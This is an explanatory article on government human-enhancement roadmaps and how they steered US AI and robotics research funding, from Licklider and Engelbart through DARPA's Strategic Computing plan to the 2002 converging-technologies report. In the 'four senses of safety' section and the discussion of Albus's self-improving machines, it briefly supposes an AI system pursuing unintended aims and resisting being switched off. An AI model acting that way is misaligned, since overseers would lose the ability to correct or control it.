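# Government human-enhancement roadmaps and their effect on AI and robotics research

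## How a government vision can turn into research money

Human-enhancement roadmaps are public documents in which governments, or experts working for them, propose to raise human abilities with new technology and ask for research money to do it. Since 1960, governments in the United States, Europe, Japan and China have published such plans or similar ones. Many of the plans depend on joining people to machines through brain implants, robotic limbs or software that does part of a person's thinking, and officials have used them to justify spending on artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics. Scholars disagree about how much difference the plans made. Some sociologists argue that a shared vision of the future leads money and people to move into one line of research at the expense of others. Sceptics reply that scientists adopt the new vocabulary but continue the same research.

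A roadmap in the strict sense includes a future capability, steps or dates for reaching it, and a request for research money. One example is a 2002 US report on "converging technologies", the proposed merging of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science (NBIC). Roadmaps usually use visionary framing, which means justifying present research with a far-reaching picture of the future it should bring about.

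Human enhancement means using technology to raise physical or mental abilities above their usual level. A memory implant would count as enhancement in a healthy pilot, but not in a patient with a head injury, because it would restore an ability the patient had lost. Funding documents can easily confuse the two uses, since one device can serve both. For example, the same document may describe a brain–computer interface, which reads signals from the brain or sends signals to it, as both a medical aid and a route to new human abilities.

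Augmentation uses an outside tool or machine partner to extend what a person can do without changing their body. For example, a programmer might work with an AI system that drafts code. Plans for augmentation tend to lead more directly to AI and robotics spending, because the machine has to supply the added ability.

### From a workshop to a grant

A hypothetical US report that promises aircraft steered by thought might begin with a workshop funded by a government agency. Scientists, officials and company researchers meet for a few days, and the organisers publish the report. Some participants may run laboratories that would gain from its recommendations, so readers have reason not to treat the report as a neutral forecast.

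The report does not itself provide money, so an agency's leaders first have to adopt some part of it as a priority, by planning a programme or opening an office, and then include a sum for it in their budget request. For defence research, the request is a long list called the R-1, which the Pentagon sends to the oversight committees of Congress with the President's budget, according to the preface to the Department of Defense's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2025). (RDT&E stands for research, development, test and evaluation.) Congress can raise, cut or refuse each sum, and the amounts it approves become law in the yearly defense appropriations act.

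The agency then publishes a call for proposals, which tells researchers what it wants and how it will judge applications. Laboratories apply, and the agency awards grants or contracts to those it selects. By this point, the vision of an aircraft steered by thought may have narrowed to a three-year contract for recording signals from the motor cortex of monkeys. At every stage, someone could have narrowed the vision or substituted an older project.

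Defence officials start building a budget more than a year before the money arrives, so if spending jumps within months of a roadmap's publication, the increase probably reflects earlier decisions.

Defence gets most of the attention in this literature on budgets because of its size. Sargent (2022), in *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)*, a guide for congressional staff, put the department's share of federal research and development money at 41.1 percent, or $65.7 billion of $159.6 billion, in fiscal year 2022. Much of that pays for engineering on particular weapons. The early-stage portion, which the department calls science and technology, came to $21.5 billion in fiscal 2024, about 15 percent of the main research account, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Other governments use different instruments, but their visions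 also have to be written into a budget.

### What a program element shows and hides

The basic unit of the US defence research budget is the program element, a numbered line with its own yearly sum and written justification. In research lines, the first two digits are 06 and the next two give the stage of the work: 01 for basic research, 02 for applied research, 03 for advanced technology development, and so on towards finished systems. A line that starts with 0602 therefore funds applied research. The letter at the end of the number identifies the organisation requesting the money.

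Each line has a supporting document, called an R-2 exhibit, that describes the programme and justifies the sum. Where a program element contains several projects, officials write a separate R-2a for each, as AcqNotes' *RDT&E Programs Budget Exhibit* explains. In principle, these exhibits are close to ideal evidence for tracing a roadmap's effect, because they appear every year in the same format and link descriptions of the work to dollar amounts.

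In practice they have serious faults. *Defense Acquisitions* (2007), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, covers every program element code in the Pentagon's $73.2 billion research request for fiscal 2007 and 47 of the exhibits. About a third of the money, $23.5 billion, was requested under codes that didn't identify it as research, because the rules let work on fielded or production-ready weapons keep the code of the force that uses them. Of the remaining codes, 65 percent misstated the stage of development. GAO concluded that the codes gave only limited visibility into 85 percent of the requested funds.

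That figure is less worrying for the present subject because codes for the three earliest stages were generally right, and speculative work on brains, robots and machine reasoning mostly belongs to those stages. The written justifications are a bigger problem. GAO's staff found narratives that looked like "copy and paste" from earlier years, and few that reported what a programme had achieved. One exhibit, for a $315 million request to fund a new generation of navigation satellites, described the planned work as "Begin Modernization Segment." Exhibits also did not consistently identify links between related projects. These links matter when an agency closes one budget line and opens another under a new title, because the new line starts from zero and looks like growth. Without a cross-reference, the reader has to guess which line it replaced.

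A budget request is good evidence of what officials wanted to be seen funding but weaker evidence of what laboratories did, even if officials complete every section of a program element. None of the standard sections calls for a list of the laboratories that get the money. Classified research is also hard to find because the Congressional Research Service counts it under operational system development, far from the basic science where a reader would look for it. Sums can also move after Congress has voted them. The Pentagon may make smaller transfers between programmes without asking first, and GAO's 2004 report *Defense Acquisitions* found that the department had no overall system for tracking them. The department's reports to Congress also left out the money it had withheld from research programmes in fiscal 2002 and 2003.

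### How a promise becomes a requirement

The sociology of expectations is the best-developed theory of how visions affect research. Van Lente's doctoral thesis, *Promising technology* (1993), made the theory's central claim that people turn promises about a technology into requirements. Borup, Brown, van Lente and colleagues later presented the approach in a journal editorial, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (2006).

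Borup and Konrad (2004) describe how a promise can lead to research funding in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*. In their account, a promise starts as a vague picture of a possible world. People who take it seriously ask what would have to work for it to come true, and they turn the answers into specific functions that someone must deliver. Those functions define a protected space, which is a funded project where researchers can pursue the promise before they have useful results. The project's results then lead to a revised promise, and the cycle starts again.

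Suppose the promise for the imaginary aircraft is that pilots will fly it by thought. A programme manager turns this into a requirement, for example that a decoder must distinguish left from right in a tenth of a second. Once that requirement is in a programme plan, a laboratory that builds decoders is meeting an official need and no longer has to argue that decoders are interesting. This helps because the Pentagon's regulation, which Sargent quotes, defines applied research as study of the means to meet "a recognized and specific need", and a roadmap is one way to get a need recognised.

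Sociologists call such expectations performative, meaning that talk about the future changes what people do now. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a paper on corporate visions of advanced AI, summarizes Borup and colleagues as arguing that promising a technology attracts the investment, talent and legitimacy that make success more likely. *Promises, promises, promises* (Nerlich, 2017) points out that ordinary speakers hear "promise" as a commitment that somebody can break, while these scholars mostly mean potential, as in "a promising field". A government can therefore miss every date in its roadmap without clearly breaking its word.

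Under this theory, visions can still fail. Borup and Konrad noted that the gap between promise and activity may persist through repeated cycles, and that expectations can collapse suddenly after a period of hype. A vague promise may even hinder its own fulfilment. Parandian, Rip and te Kulve (2012), in *Dual dynamics of promises, and waiting games around emerging nanotechnologies*, found that open-ended promises were influential in policy debate but left companies reluctant to invest. Nobody had specified who would want the product, so each company waited for the others to act first. On this evidence, a government roadmap could win public money and still produce little technology.

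### The case for relabelling

A simpler rival account is relabelling, which means describing work already funded or planned in the words of a new roadmap. Researchers need grants, and relabelling is the easiest way to respond when funders announce a new theme. For example, a group that has recorded brain signals for ten years adds a paragraph about human enhancement to its next proposal and changes nothing in the laboratory. Officials have the same incentive when they defend an existing budget line. Steering, by contrast, happens when a roadmap causes a change in which research gets funded.

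Borup and Konrad wrote that nanotechnology had served largely as an umbrella term that gathered activities from existing areas such as materials physics, chemistry and biochemistry, and "to some extent aligned" them. Gathering existing work under a new term is relabelling, and any alignment that happened would be a mild form of steering. Both can occur in the same field, so the dispute is over how much of each took place.

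The most useful numbers come from ordinary British research grants. In *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, Madsen and Nielsen (2024) studied 10,475 grant holders in physics, engineering and bioscience. They matched scientists who won thematic grants, where the funder sets the aims, with similar scientists who had proposed their own aims. They then used citation links to sort each person's publications into topics, and compared the mix before, during and after the grant. Citations are a better measure than keywords here because a scientist can rename a project more easily than change the literature it builds on. Holders of thematic grants shifted their interests more than the others, but both groups tended to drift back toward their earlier topics when the money ended.

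That result doesn't fully fit either account. The shift is more than relabelling, but the drift back suggests that much of the steering lasts about as long as the funding. The result also concerns routine funding themes, and a grand national vision might influence people more than these do, or less.

### Four tests of steering

To separate steering from relabelling in a particular case, one can check four things.

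1. Is the money new or renamed? A new budget line counts for little if an older line with similar contents shrank by the same amount. The comparison has to cover the years before the roadmap as well as those after it.
2. Did the wording of calls for proposals change? A phrase borrowed from the roadmap for the introduction of a call is weak evidence. A new technical target, or a new criterion for choosing winners, is much stronger.
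3. Did the recipients or their methods change? If the same laboratories go on doing the same experiments, the roadmap probably changed their vocabulary and little else.
4. Did the work survive after the vision faded? Steering that outlasts its slogan leaves behind research groups, training programmes or tools that people still use.

The tests can give conflicting results. For example, existing money under a new name may go to entirely new people, which would still count as steering. Survival is the hardest test to interpret, since research that outlives a vision may never have depended on it.

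None of the four can show what would have happened in the same country in the same years without the roadmap. New money might have come anyway, because of a war, a rival's progress or cheaper computers. Calls for proposals may follow a fashion that also shaped the roadmap, and recipients change as one generation of scientists replaces another. A flat budget can also hide an effect, since the roadmap may have prevented a cut.

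Researchers who study single grants have found partial substitutes for the missing comparison. Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, compared the output of grant winners with that of rejected applicants and of similar scientists who never applied. A team using Swiss, Norwegian and Danish funding data, in *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*, compared targeted grants with untargeted ones, and its first results suggested that publications align closely with targeted funding. That alignment alone doesn't show that funding changed what scientists studied, because some of it could come from scientists relabelling their existing work. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, a US working paper, notes that little causal evidence links funding to research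 direction and that most existing studies concern the health sciences. A national roadmap has no rejected applicants to compare with, so judgments about whether it steered research rest on timing, documents and participants' memories, and they deserve caution.

### Four senses of safety

"Safety" in these plans can refer to four different problems. All four appear in one hypothetical example, a brain implant that lets a soldier direct a group of drones while an AI system handles the details of flight.

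A brain implant may injure a soldier through infection or a failing electrode. Medical trials and device regulators already deal with this kind of harm to users or patients. Even if the implant is safe, the army may pressure soldiers to accept it, or may read more from their brains than they agreed to share. Governments sometimes fund research on such social and ethical effects under the label ELSI (ethical, legal and social implications).

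Reliability and security concern whether the equipment works as its designers specified, including under attack. A decoder that mistakes "hold" for "fire" is unreliable, and a radio link that an enemy can take over is insecure. Engineers can often define the correct behaviour and test for it.

Loss of control is the risk that a very capable AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend, and that they cannot correct it. The drones in this case may fly perfectly and the link may be secure while the system works towards something nobody asked for and resists being switched off. More testing against the specification might not help, because training may have given the system the wrong aims.

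A plan can discuss one of these problems at length and ignore the others, so counting the word "safety" is a poor guide to its priorities. Funding is a better guide, because a programme has to compete for it with everything else in the budget, whereas a paragraph on ethics requires no money. Roadmap writers also have little reason to dwell on danger when they are asking for funds. Borup and Konrad likewise observed that positive expectations outnumbered negative ones in most fields of science and technology.

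## From man-computer symbiosis to Strategic Computing, 1960 to 1993

J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who had taken part in an air-defence study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), directed much of the early US government money for joining people to computers. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he proposed that a person and a computer should work on a problem together, in conversation. The computers of the time were too slow for that. A user had to think the whole problem through in advance, hand it to a programmer and wait perhaps a week for a printout.

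Licklider based his case for the partnership partly on a small experiment. In 1957 he recorded how he spent his working hours and found that he spent about 85 percent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours converting six sets of results into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see what they meant. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate, but concluded that machines could do most of this preparatory work better than people.

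In Licklider's division of labour, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle very unlikely events, for which nobody had written a program. The computer would turn hypotheses into models and test the models against data, run simulations, plot graphs and search for information.

Licklider expected the partnership between people and computers to be temporary. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership, which left 15 years to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". To avoid an argument with AI enthusiasts, he conceded that machines alone would have "dominance" in thinking in the distant future, and he did not treat this prospect as a danger.

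Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, defined the idea more broadly in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. He wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person, their tools, the language they think in and their working methods. His main example was an architect who designs a building on a screen with the help of a computer "clerk". The architect decides on the form of the building, and the clerk redraws it from any angle and calculates that one window will dazzle drivers between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart recommended starting with a system for computer programmers, so that each gain in effectiveness could speed up the research that followed.

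Both men proposed augmentation, since neither wanted to alter the body. Licklider's article was not strictly a roadmap because it did not request money. Engelbart's report came closer because it recommended a research programme to an agency that could fund one. Before finishing the report, Engelbart wrote in a *Letter to Vannevar Bush and Program On Human Effectiveness* that he had long met almost nothing but negative reactions, and that the Air Force was now paying for half his time. Research funding and a new centre followed the report, according to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'*.

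### Licklider's office

In 1962 the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the Pentagon had set up in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, hired Licklider to start its Information Processing Techniques Office and gave him a budget. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) is the fullest account of what followed. ARPA commissioned the history but stopped funding it before the two historians had finished. It describes an office with a handful of staff that gave large, loosely supervised contracts to a few universities, chiefly MIT, Stanford and what became Carnegie Mellon.

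Licklider's main interest was time-sharing, in which one large computer divides its attention among many users so that each can work with it directly. The largest early project was MIT's Project MAC, which stood for both "Multiple Access Computer" and "Machine-Aided Cognition". It spent roughly a third of its $2.3 million yearly budget on AI, with few specific objectives, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). That was far more than the field was used to. When John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started MIT's AI project in 1957, they asked for a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. The National Research Council concluded that Licklider's office turned AI research from a collection of small projects into a large, high-profile field.

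Interactive computing produced results sooner. Besides time-sharing, the office supported computer graphics and the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In 1960 Licklider had imagined a network of "thinking centers" within 10 or 15 years, and the ARPANET's first four nodes began operating in 1969, so this part of the vision arrived roughly on time. The network's planners had intended it for sharing distant computers, but users cared more about e-mail.

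This episode does well on the four tests of steering. The money was new, since the Air Force and Navy had paid for earlier AI work only on a much smaller scale. It also built up research groups and trained many graduate students. Time-sharing and networking outlasted Licklider's slogan. The test of calls for proposals hardly applies, because the office made few demands. Allen Newell, an AI pioneer at Carnegie Mellon, told an interviewer that ARPA "didn't have any control over the money they'd given us".

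The 1960 article itself is harder to credit, because engineers were already developing time-sharing systems when it appeared, as Licklider noted in it. His ideas had their effect mainly because the agency put him in charge of the money, a position few roadmap writers have held. Roland and Shiman report that he worked with a former MIT colleague on the proposal for Project MAC, apparently reviewed it without outside advice, and later returned to MIT to direct the project.

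This freedom began to shrink in 1970, when Congress barred the Pentagon from basic research without a direct military use. Congress repealed the rule a year later, but the department still followed its intent, and in 1972 Congress had "Defense" added to the agency's name, making it DARPA. Larry Roberts, who ran the computing office at the time, recalled that officials stressed possible impact over theory in their AI submissions to Congress. The office also sent university budgets back with advice on how to label the research, and sometimes rewrote them in words that Congress wanted to hear. The research itself also changed after George Heilmeier became DARPA's director in 1975 and demanded practical results. Basic research fell from about 60 percent of the office's spending in the early 1970s to 42 percent in fiscal 1980.

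### The making of the 1983 plan

Robert Kahn, an engineer who had helped design the ARPANET, took over the office in 1979 on condition that its budget would grow. He believed chip-making, parallel computers (machines that split a problem among many processors) and AI were ready for rapid progress. In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build computers with human-like intelligence.

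The Japanese announcement was very useful to Kahn, but he had started asking for more money two years earlier, so it mostly affected the size and timing of his request. His new director at DARPA, Robert Cooper, came to think that Japan's main aim was machine translation and that the project was no great threat to the United States, but he saw it as a good argument for new funds. Others were sincerely alarmed, among them Michael Dertouzos, the director of MIT's computer science laboratory, who wrote to the presidents of computer companies about it.

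Kahn's first draft, in September 1982, proposed spending $648 million to $730 million over six years, on top of the existing computing budget. He gave military uses a minor place and expected only one or two to get far in that time. Cooper thought Congress would never pay for a "technology base" and insisted that the plan include weapons and dates. He prevailed over Kahn, who thought it more or less futile to promise particular applications in advance, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*.

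DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) was a roadmap that arranged the work in layers. The bottom layer was shared facilities such as networks and chip-making services, followed by microelectronics, new computer designs, and "intelligent" functions such as vision and speech. The top layer was three military demonstrations. In theory, the requirements of each layer would guide work on the one below, so that the demonstrations would "pull" the whole technology forward.

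The Army's demonstration was an autonomous land vehicle that could plan its own route on a scouting mission, cross up to 50 kilometres of country and reach 60 kilometres an hour. For the Air Force, DARPA proposed a "pilot's associate", a talking assistant that would monitor the aircraft's systems, take over routine chores and learn its pilot's habits. The Navy would get a battle management system for an aircraft-carrier group that would infer the enemy's intentions, generate possible responses, simulate their outcomes, rank them and explain the ranking to the commander. Once the commander had chosen a response, the system would write and distribute the orders.

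All three depended on expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement with hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. DARPA's planners estimated that the vehicle would need about 6,500 rules, applied at 7,000 a second. Existing systems managed 50 to 100 a second. The vehicle's vision was a harder problem. An experimental university robot needed 15 minutes of computing for every metre it moved down a corridor. In one section of the plan, the planners estimated that the vehicle's vision would need 10 billion to 100 billion instructions a second, and in a later section they gave a figure of a trillion operations for the long-range goals. They got these targets by scaling up from laboratory experiments, so the figures are less precise than they look.

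DARPA also set dated goals for each function:

| Fiscal year | Vision | Speech | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Recognise simple terrain and crude objects | 100 words from one known speaker, in severe noise | Some understanding of commands and database queries |
| 1988 | Match landmarks to a map in simple terrain | Sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary, adapting to the speaker, in low noise | Understand paragraph-length intelligence reports on one subject |
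| 1989–90 | Recognise landmarks and obstacles in complex terrain | Connected speech from any speaker, 200 words, in severe noise | Converse with a user about a planning task |
| 1992–93 | Carry out reconnaissance in a changing environment | Sentences from any speaker, 10,000 words, in moderate noise | Understand streams of text and explain them to several users |

The plan's introduction kept Licklider's idea of a partnership between people and machines. Citizens would have machines as "capable associates" that could "greatly augment each person's ability", leaving people freer to set objectives and make judgements. But in the same passage the planners also anticipated machines that would perform complex tasks with complete autonomy. The pilot's associate was meant to augment a person's abilities, while the land vehicle was meant to operate without a driver.

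### Spending and results

DARPA asked for $50 million in fiscal 1984, $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986, and estimated about $600 million for the first five years. The three demonstrations it used to sell the programme to Congress accounted for $48 million, or 16 percent, of the $295 million requested for the first three years. The planners expected that share to rise steeply in the late 1980s, but most of the early money was for the research and equipment that Kahn had wanted all along.

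Roland and Shiman estimate that DARPA actually spent an extra $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. That total covers twice as many years as the $600 million estimate, and the planners had expected yearly costs to peak around the end of the decade, so DARPA probably spent less than its original plan implied. One cause was Congress's 1985 deficit-reduction law, which disrupted the programme.

They conclude that, in its central aim, "the connection failed." The programme never produced the machine intelligence it had promised, although it had some remarkable technical successes. They trace part of the trouble to its founders. Kahn wanted to push new ideas out of university laboratories, while Cooper wanted military applications to pull them out, and the two halves of the programme at times worked against each other.

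The timetable weakened the link between the layers from the start. The plan called for the first working vision system in fiscal 1986, but contractors would not start receiving the new, faster AI computers until 1987, so anyone building a demonstration on schedule had to begin with older machines.

Expert systems were another weak point. Fikes and Garvey, in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2020), a broadly admiring history of DARPA's role in AI, write that these programs were meant to supply the intelligence in all three applications. Researchers had already found that simple rules produced impressive results quickly and then ran into limits. For example, a program made only of uniform if-then rules could not distinguish a cause from a chance association or replace a human expert, and faster hardware would not have changed that.

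DARPA dropped the weak parts of Strategic Computing and regrouped the strong ones under a new name, high performance computing, with "grand challenges" replacing machine intelligence as the goal. Fikes and Garvey count software tools for building expert systems among the programme's products. A reviewer of the history, in *Computer technology* in Issues in Science and Technology, argued that it would be misleading to call the programme a failure, since its aims were so varied and had to shift as problems appeared. That is a fair judgement of the research but a less convincing defence of the roadmap, because the same reviewer described the successor effort, which centred on supercomputers and networks for number-crunching, as a far stretch from advancing machine intelligence.

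The roadmap brought a lot of new money to research. Kahn's office had a total budget of $82 million in 1982, and the roadmap called for almost twice that in its third year alone, though other DARPA offices shared the money. Some growth would probably have come anyway, because defence spending was already rising fast and Kahn had begun to win increases before the roadmap existed.

The change in what DARPA asked of researchers is stronger evidence. DARPA replaced the open-ended grants of the 1960s with numerical targets and planned to award most of the hardware and software work by competition. It also planned to shift more of the work to industry, which would build the applications and supply most of the staff, partly to avoid taking too many people from university departments. The most advanced AI research would stay largely with the universities and with people DARPA chose directly.

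The plan itself shows some relabelling of existing work. DARPA had funded computer vision "for some years", its chip-making service already existed, and the battle management system grew out of a project under way on the carrier *Carl Vinson*. The results of the survival test are mixed, because parallel computing prospered but the goal of a thinking machine lapsed. The office that Licklider founded disappeared in a 1986 reorganisation, and DARPA revived it only in 2002, for a new programme on cognitive systems.

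### The argument over reliability

In the plan's most troubling passage, DARPA's planners wrote that defences against nuclear missiles would have to react so fast that "almost complete reliance" on automation was likely. They added in the next sentence that the factors affecting decisions would be very complex and unpredictable.

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group of American computer scientists concerned about military uses of their field, attacked this combination. Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman set out its case in 1984. Ornstein had himself worked with Kahn on the winning bid to build the ARPANET. They argued that any computer system may act wrongly in a situation its designers did not foresee, and that AI does not remove this limit. Nobody can test a battle system under the conditions of a real nuclear war, so its first full test would be the war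 itself. They concluded that such systems should not make decisions where a mistake could be devastating, and they feared that promises of machine intelligence would give leaders false confidence.

DARPA's planners had argued nearly the reverse the year before. They thought the inflexible software already in use was the greater danger. Their example was a radar that tracked approaching aircraft until an enemy sent four planes together that then split off in different directions. The radar jittered around the midpoint between them and lost all four, and programmers at home needed several days to correct it. The planners argued that an expert system could explain its reasoning to its users, who could quickly change its knowledge when the enemy changed tactics. In the battle management system, a human commander would still choose the course of action.

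This is a reasonable answer for a carrier group if the commander has time to question the advice. It does not work for missile defence, where the planners themselves expected people to have almost no time. The naval system also strengthened the critics' point about testing, because it was supposed to modify its own rules after each phase of a battle. The version giving advice an hour later would not be the one that engineers had approved.

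The dispute was about reliability, and neither the plan nor this criticism of it dealt with loss of control. The plan's cost summary has four headings (military applications, technology base, infrastructure and programme support) and no separate line for safety. Money for reliability went into engineering, such as radiation-resistant chips. The planners required tests of the finished applications, but these were to measure military performance. They would judge the pilot's associate by comparing how well pilots fought with and without it on an instrumented combat range.

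## The US converging-technologies report of 2002 and what followed it

*Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, published in June 2002, is probably the best-known government-sponsored plan for human enhancement. Its editors, Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge, both worked at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic research at US universities. Roco, an engineer, was the agency's senior adviser on nanotechnology, and Bainbridge was a sociologist. The report came out of a workshop that NSF and the Department of Commerce held on 3 and 4 December 2001. It contains more than fifty contributions by officials, academics and company researchers, some of them written after the workshop.

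A White House subcommittee that coordinated federal nanotechnology research, chaired by Roco himself, had requested the workshop. *Of Visions, Dreams and Nightmares*, a 2004 conference report by Coenen, Rader and Fleischer, describes the convergence initiative as a by-product of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the federal programme that Roco had helped to build. It traces the convergence initiative's rhetoric to a 1999 NSF workshop report on nanotechnology, in which the futurist James Canton had already predicted that nanotechnology would converge with computers, networks and biotechnology and give people choices no earlier society had faced.

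The 2002 report carried a disclaimer that it did not represent the government, but *Konvergierende Technologien und Wissenschaften* (Coenen, 2008), a long German survey of convergence policy, found that people often mistook the initiative for official US policy. The title page of a sequel, *Managing Nano-Bio-Info-Cogno Innovations* (Bainbridge and Roco, 2006), shows how easy the mistake was to make. It lists Bainbridge and Roco's NSF affiliations above the name of the White House subcommittee and puts the disclaimer in a footnote.

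### The argument from size

The editors based their case for convergence on what they called "material unity at the nanoscale". The nanoscale runs from 1 to 100 nanometres, and a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre. Bainbridge and Roco later explained why this scale mattered so much to them. A DNA molecule is about 3 nanometres wide, and some transistors of the time were 50. The gap between two neurons, which chemical signals have to cross, is also on this scale. Biologists, chip designers and brain scientists therefore work with structures of similar size, and instruments that one group develops may help the others.

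*Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* argued that shared tools would let scientists study the brain in much finer detail and build devices small enough to work inside the body. Engineers could then use that knowledge to improve memory, senses, health and communication.

The first part of this is sound and describes work that was already happening in laboratories. The step to the mind is much weaker, because measuring the gap between two neurons does not explain what a network of billions of them computes. Coenen and colleagues similarly complained that most of the technological visions depended on cognitive science, yet the contributors said least about what that field could and could not do. Bainbridge and Roco agreed that cognitive science, in which they included parts of AI, was the least mature of the four fields. They argued that "for this very reason, it holds very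 great promise", but the same argument would justify funding almost any struggling subject.

The benefits promised in the report went well beyond better memory. Coenen and colleagues quote passages from it on world peace, universal prosperity and a network of billions of people comparable to a single brain. One contributor wanted a predictive science of social behaviour so that authorities could take "advanced corrective actions" before people did serious harm.

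Much of the report was nevertheless closer to the augmentation of the 1960s than to altering bodies. In *Converging Technologies for Enhancing Human Performance*, Spohrer and Engelbart (2003) sketched what convergence might mean for science and business, and counted the abilities of whole populations, as well as individuals, as human performance. That fits Engelbart's older idea of improving people, tools and working methods together.

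### Brains, robots and a machine mind

The editors listed twenty visions they thought achievable within 20 years if the country made the right investments. The first was a fast, direct link between brains and machines, which would change factory work, driving, warfare, sport and art. Another was that robots and software agents would become far more useful because they would work on "principles compatible with human goals", awareness and personality.

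In that second vision on the 2002 list, the editors treated compatibility with human goals as a product feature and expected it to arrive along with the rest of the technology. AI safety researchers who worry about loss of control consider it a hard problem that must be solved before very capable machines are safe.

The contributors also proposed a Human Cognome Project, named after the Human Genome Project, to map the structure and functions of the human mind. The analogy was loose, but it appealed to people seeking large budgets because the genome project had just produced its first drafts. Genome researchers were looking for a sequence of about three billion chemical letters and could measure how much of it they had. Nobody had an equivalent unit for the mind, so the cognome project had no obvious way to measure its progress.

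The chapter on national security described uninhabited combat vehicles. Aircraft would carry an artificial brain able to imitate a skilled fighter pilot, and would take off, navigate, identify targets and land by themselves, possibly with the exception of strategic and firing decisions. DARPA also had a chapter on its plans for enhancing soldiers. Of the report's themes, security was the closest to programmes that already had funding.

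James Albus, an engineer at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, contributed the most detailed proposal for a thinking machine. His essay, "Engineering of Mind to Enhance Human Productivity", set out an architecture with four parts:

- Sensory processing turns raw signals into objects and events, and compares them with what the machine expected to find.
- World modelling keeps an estimate of the surroundings and predicts what would happen under a given plan.
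- Value judgement scores those predicted results for cost, risk and benefit.
- Behaviour generation picks the plan with the best score and breaks it into smaller tasks.

In Albus's design, the same loop repeats at several levels. A high level might plan a route over the next hour while a low one adjusts the steering many times a second. Albus had worked on versions of the architecture for years, and the Army was using one in experimental driverless vehicles, so the report was placing existing robotics research within a much broader account of converging technologies.

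Albus also discussed machines that reproduce and improve themselves, which he treated as a source of wealth. If robots can build better robots, production can grow without more workers, and each generation lowers the cost of the next. Both abilities are also central to the argument about losing control of such machines. In an architecture like his, a mistake in the value-judgement part would make the machine pursue the wrong plan competently, and a machine that redesigned itself could pass the mistake on to its successors.

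### Ethics, side effects and the critics

The contributors recommended immediate work on ethical, legal and social questions, funding for research on the implications, and a government organisation to monitor the risk of unwanted side effects so that it could correct them early. This proposal was more practical than those in many later plans because it made an institution responsible, although it included no cost estimate.

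Coenen and colleagues were much harsher, writing that the initiative largely avoided discussion of ethical, legal and social issues and lacked any assessment of hazards. Both descriptions can be true, because the contributors called for monitoring of side effects but did little of it themselves. A general duty to monitor also does not specify which harms count. Toxic particles and unfair access to implants would need different experts, and neither group would be likely to notice a robot with the wrong aims.

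In 2003 the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, addressed safety in the social sense. According to Coenen and colleagues, it found the report's "insouciance" about enhancement disquieting and warned of a "humanly diminished" Brave New World. The Council worried about what people might lose if the technology worked, a concern that better testing of an implant would not resolve.

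In Britain, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering objected in 2004 that the report mixed science with science fiction and disregarded mainstream research. Coenen divides the criticism into two kinds, one about feasibility and one about politics and values. Critics who thought the visions were fantasy had little reason to fear them, while some of those who did fear them accepted the enthusiasts' forecasts almost entirely. In Coenen's account, the optimists and those who predicted disaster shared most of their assumptions and encouraged each other.

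A month after the plan appeared, CNET reported on it and mentioned people who feared that "supersmart robots" might do more harm than good. It also suggested that the document might one day be seen as "a seminal road map to the future", but was unsure whether anyone would, or should, follow the recommendations.

From 2003 the dispute became part of the American culture wars over bioethics. Coenen reports that powerful figures in the initiative were then seeking an open alliance with transhumanists, members of a small international movement that wants to overcome the limits of the human body, including death. This probably made the initiative less useful to officials who needed votes in Congress.

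The organisers changed their vocabulary after a second workshop, in February 2003, and published a volume with more about social responsibility, democratic rights and the needs of different cultures. One contributor proposed a research project on "the language that can best be used to advance our common cause", one of the most open admissions of visionary framing in the record. Coenen and colleagues thought the substance had become more radical in places. Canton now mentioned eugenics and misuse by autocratic governments, but still held that human enhancement was inevitable. Bainbridge predicted that a biological approach to social science would "allow us to engineer culture".

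They also found serious work among the contributions, including essays by the ethicist George Khushf and the sociologist Sherry Turkle. By the third volume, several chapters covered ethics and law. In his chapter of that volume, Roco named privacy and the toxicity of new materials as immediate concerns, and human integrity, dignity and welfare as longer-term ones. These concerns fall under harm to users and social effects, two of the four senses of safety. He did not list loss of control as a concern.

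### Following the money

The report's main recommendation was a national research priority area on converging technologies for human performance. The government never created one. In 2008 Coenen found that policy activity around the world still consisted mostly of foresight studies, conferences and social research attached to nanotechnology. The main exception was the European Union, which had announced a series of project grants under the "converging technologies" label. The United States, where the term originated, had no comparable funding line.

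The National Nanotechnology Initiative did have money, and a quick look at its budget could suggest that the report was a great success. Its official totals, in millions of dollars, more than quadrupled in five years:

| Fiscal year | Nanotechnology spending | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 270 | – |
| 2001 | 464 | +72% |
| 2002 | 697 | +50% |
| 2003 | 863 | +24% |
| 2004 | 989 | +15% |
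| 2005 | 1,200 | +21% |

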